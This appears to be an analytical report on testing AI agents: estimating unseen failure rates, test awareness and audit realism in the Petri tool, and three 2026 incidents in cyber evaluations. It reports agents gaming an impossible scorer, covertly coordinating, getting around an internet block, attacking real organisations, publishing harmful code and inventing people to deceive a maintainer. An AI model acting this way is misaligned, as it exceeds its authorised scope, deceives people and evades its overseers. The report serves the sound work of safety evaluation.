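Each of these numbers would allow the company with the invoice agent to make a different claim. The figures in the table are invented.

| Method | What testers must supply | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing | A random sample of use, a rule for sorting runs | About 0.12% of runs like September's will show a kind of failure not yet on our list |
| Blind-spot mass | The same, plus a threshold | 20% of such runs belong to kinds of situation with fewer than five tests |
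| Extreme-value forecast | A named behaviour, a sample of requests | Among 100,000 requests like our test requests, the worst will make the agent reveal a password in about 2% of runs |
| Iterative unalignment | A named behaviour, one situation, the model's weights | With this mailbox, the agent will delete the folder in about one run in ten million |

The qualifier "like September's" is as important as the percentage, because new tools or new attackers can make the sample obsolete. Also, no sample of September's mailboxes can support a claim about every mailbox that someone could write.

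Even a correct probability doesn't measure how much harm the missing failures would do. At 0.12%, the company should expect about 12 runs with new kinds of failure in the next 10,000. The damage could be trivial, or one of these runs could cost €2 million. The 12 kinds seen once help to estimate how common the missing kinds are, but not how severe they are. This uncertainty about severity matters much more than whether the true probability is 0.08% or 0.16%.

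One version of Pal and colleagues' measure multiplies each state's probability by a weight for its consequences. In their example, a fall has a weight of 1.0 and walking 0.2. This weighting works for rare states that somebody has listed, but nobody can choose a weight for a failure they have never imagined.

The company can still limit the damage without knowing what the failures are. If the payment tool allows one payment of at most €1,000 per run and the agent can do no other harm, 12 failed runs cost at most €12,000. The damage from an agent with a browser and a shell has no such limit, so the same 0.12% failure rate could mean almost any amount of damage.

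## Do search results hold outside the test?

The company with the invoice agent could take its random sample from the agent's real work, but a search program has to invent mailboxes. Its findings may not hold in real ones, because the simulation may differ from the real system. For example, an invented payment tool might accept an account number that the bank would reject. The agent may also recognise that it is in a test, which researchers call test awareness, and behave differently.

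Simulation errors and an agent's suspicion that it is being tested can occur separately. An agent that suspects nothing may still pay the wrong amount because emails in the simulated mailbox contradict each other. And even in an exact copy of the company's software, an agent may suspect a test if the user's request sounds like something only a tester would write.

Suppose the invoice agent pays a fraudster in 10% of runs when it believes the mailbox is real, but in only 1% when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 80% of test runs, testers will measure a failure rate of 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%) instead of 10%. A search program also uses the agent's reactions to choose its next test, so it may abandon a dangerous email because the agent suspected a test in that run.

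### Picking the test out of two conversations

Testers can look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but a model may react to a test without mentioning it. They can also ask a model to rate how realistic a conversation is. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried such ratings with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes confidently classed real conversations as tests. They preferred a measure based on comparisons, the realism win rate:

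1. Petri's auditor holds a test conversation, called an audit, with the target model.
2. A program pairs the transcript with each of 25 real transcripts, all from one researcher's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
3. A judge reads each pair, knowing that one of the two is a test, and decides which is more realistic.
4. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test.

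A judge that could not tell an audit from real use would pick the audit half the time, so a perfectly realistic audit should score about 50%.

In the main experiment, the target had to repair a program until it passed a set of automated checks, one of which no repair could satisfy. The user asked the target not to change the checks. Each version of the auditor ran ten audits on each of five such tasks, for a total of 50 audits and 1,250 pairs per version. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge.

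The standard auditor, which generates everything itself, had a realism win rate of 4.6%, or about 58 pairs. When Kissane and colleagues gave it a library of real deployment resources (standing instructions, tool definitions and program code), the rate rose to 32.8%, or 410 pairs. In their analysis of the judge's reasons on one task, complaints that the test was "too clean" were less common with the library, but mentions of contradictory tool results were slightly more common, probably because the auditor had more material to keep consistent.

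Both figures depend on which real conversations are used for comparison, and one person's routine programming can't represent all use of a coding agent. A judge might also pick whichever conversation is more dramatic as the test. Kissane and colleagues found signs of this when they had Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with each other. It tended to pick those with harmful requests as the tests. An audit that copied a real harmful conversation word for word might therefore score well below 50%.

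### What an unchanged hack rate shows

The hack rate is the share of audits in which the target cheated, for example by changing a check the user had told it to leave alone. It did not change significantly when the audits became more realistic. For Sonnet 4.5 and these five tasks, this is evidence that the less realistic audits had not hidden a large amount of cheating.

A smaller amount could easily have gone unnoticed. If the hack rate is near 50%, a change must be at least about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance in two sets of 50 audits. Rare failures are even harder to compare. If testers reduced the share of suspicious runs from 80% to 40% for the invoice agent, its measured failure rate would more than double, from 2.8% to 6.4%. But in 50 runs, they would expect only one or two failures before the change and about three after it.

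The result also doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 behaves the same in tests and in real use. The judge still recognised the test in two thirds of the pairs, so the target may have recognised both versions too. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are more than 99% sure whether they are in a test or in real use. The win rate doesn't measure how sure the target is, because the judge compares two finished transcripts while the target sees only its own conversation.

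The auditor was also instructed to rephrase the request and try again if the target behaved well, so the hack rate measures how often a persistent auditor got the target to cheat. Programmers may see cheating less often in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the margins of error were wide.

### When the task gives the test away

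Real instructions and tools did little for a more dramatic scenario, in which the target learns that a new version will replace it and has an opportunity to prevent its shutdown. This time the comparison was with a mixture of real conversations, some harmful or unusual. Even with the library of resources, the realism win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

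This could be a particular problem for search programs. A program that selects for severe failures will tend to move towards high-stakes situations, which are the ones a model is most likely to take for tests. For example, the mailbox in which the invoice agent could lose €2 million may be the hardest one to make believable.

Petri's developers have mostly worked on clues that a scenario is a test which they can remove without changing the scenario itself. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a realism classifier, a language model that checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and returns implausible ones for rewriting. Its researchers also revised the seed instructions, for example by giving people and places specific names and deleting phrases that stressed the lack of oversight. They kept unusual authority or access to secrets where a scenario depended on it.

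Anthropic tested the changes on ten models and counted how often each model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. For the Claude models, the median reduction was 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. These are relative reductions, so a 47.3% reduction would lower a rate of 40% to about 21%. Anthropic expected unstated suspicion of being tested to fall as well but had no firm evidence of how much. Most models misbehaved about as often as before the changes.

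According to Meridian Labs, which now maintains Petri, the realism filter is off by default. Two teams that run the same seeds can get different results if only one of them switches it on.

Petri 3.0 leaves less for the auditor to invent. Its add-on Dish runs the target inside Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI, which supplies the real standing instructions and tools. The auditor plays the user and still makes up what the tools return. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* presents the measured behaviour as closer to what the deployed agent would do, which is plausible because the auditor no longer invents the instructions or the list of tools. But the auditor can still write an unbelievable request or a tool result that contradicts an earlier one. Dish also covers only coding agents, so the company with the invoice agent would have to build an equivalent for its own software.

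### Three tests that reached real targets

Three incidents in 2026 involved situations that testers had not planned for. All three happened during tests of hacking skills. The developers' usual safeguards against misuse were switched off because the testers wanted to measure the models' maximum capability.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which they examined the agents' transcripts and messages. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

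OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then reported on tests in which agents had targeted real people. The main source is AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

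| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | About 1,200 agents in contact, about 700 in the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Real targets | Hugging Face and other services | Three organisations | An open-source project, its maintainers and others |
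| Assigned task | Exploit one specified weakness in a program | Find a hidden piece of information | Solve a hacking exercise |

### Cheating on an impossible task

The Hugging Face attack began with a familiar behavior, gaming the scorer. OpenAI's test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed with each other. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to make the scorer accept a false solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

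In March, Kissane and colleagues had also used a check that no honest solution can satisfy. OpenAI describes this kind of cheating as a long-standing problem in all current leading models, and found that training had sometimes rewarded it. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received a reward. A tester who knew all this could have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would cheat.

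The cooperation among hundreds of agents would have been harder to predict. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to leave each other messages. Some then risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent optimizing only its own score would have had little reason to do this, which suggests a second mechanism. OpenAI believes the cooperation came from training models to work in teams with an official communication tool, and that the models extended this behaviour to channels they had improvised.

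A search that tests one agent at a time would not have found this cooperation. A short test would probably have missed it too, since agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. Some of the agents worked for days, while an audit in Petri ends after 30 turns by default.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents, but parts of this combination had appeared earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. In late June, staff traced a security alert to the hacking test and decided the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling such incidents did not understand the significance of the messages at the time. People inside the company therefore already knew about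 some of the danger, and following up on what they had seen would have helped more than further searching.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

In Anthropic's incidents, test awareness had the opposite effect from the one auditors worry about. The models had instructions falsely saying that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they attacked real systems as part of the exercise. This resembles what Chen and colleagues call over-trust, in which an agent accepts information without checking it.

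The models reacted differently when they found signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. It recognised in all four that the system was real but continued, in two of them on the assumption that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
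- An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for the runs in which the model believed the false instructions, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had recognised the real target. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

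Suspecting a test doesn't always make an agent more careful. One agent may refuse to pay a suspicious invoice because it expects a tester to be watching, while another may attack a server because it thinks the server is fictional. A test can overstate how dangerous the second agent is. To find out whether an agent stops at a real target, testers need a fake target that the agent believes is real.

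### Going beyond the task

AISI's agents also exceeded the scope of their task, although nobody had told them that the internet was unavailable. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI says it had not seen agents try to manipulate real people like this before, but the conditions were more familiar. As in OpenAI's test, agents kept looking for a solution to a very hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also exceeded their scope in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI also had not explicitly forbidden them to deceive people, since it had not been clear that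 such instructions were necessary.

The three incidents only loosely support the idea that a few mechanisms appear in many situations. "Exceeding authorised scope" describes all three but covers different causes, just as "wrong payment" covers several different mistakes by the invoice agent. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were out of bounds, while several of Anthropic's runs depended on a false belief. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the second kind. OpenAI's agents already had instructions to use only the specified weakness, but put great effort into getting around them.

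### What three incidents cannot measure

AISI's rate was 8% (10 of 122 runs), and Anthropic's was 0.004% (6 of 141,006). The first is almost 2,000 times the second, but neither is an estimate of how often an agent would do such things in ordinary use. AISI chose difficult exercises and deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic counted every run it reviewed in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not the model ever came near a real target. AISI's rate also varied by model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35.

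Most of the 19 actions that AISI counted also belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that it had left online. The actions are therefore not 19 separate failures. Good-Turing estimates assume independent runs, so applying one here could be badly misleading.

The chance of failure in one particular situation is easier to estimate for the Hugging Face attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Agents that reached this situation were very likely to fail, although they were not a random selection. The incident doesn't show how often other agents would reach a similar situation.

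The software around a model can change the figures too. After the attack, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of a released product. The report attributes this to ChatGPT's software in one place and to Codex's in another. If the result holds, the original test greatly overstated the danger from the same model in that product. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself, and they cover only one type of misbehaviour on one set of tasks.

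The causes also remain partly open. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they investigated and could redact non-public information. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. They could not run the other model, an internal one responsible for most of the activity. Their scope excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's explanation of the cooperation therefore rests on its own review of the training.

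AISI still does not know when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an in-depth analysis of AISI's incident and Anthropic's own was still under way at the end of August.

Even a complete explanation of these cases would not show how often similar ones occur, because nobody knows how many have gone unnoticed. Developers who monitored agents in use, as UL 4600 requires for vehicles, could at least compare the failures they noticed with the total number of runs. But the people affected may also miss failures. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time of its disclosure, and neither had detected the intrusion.
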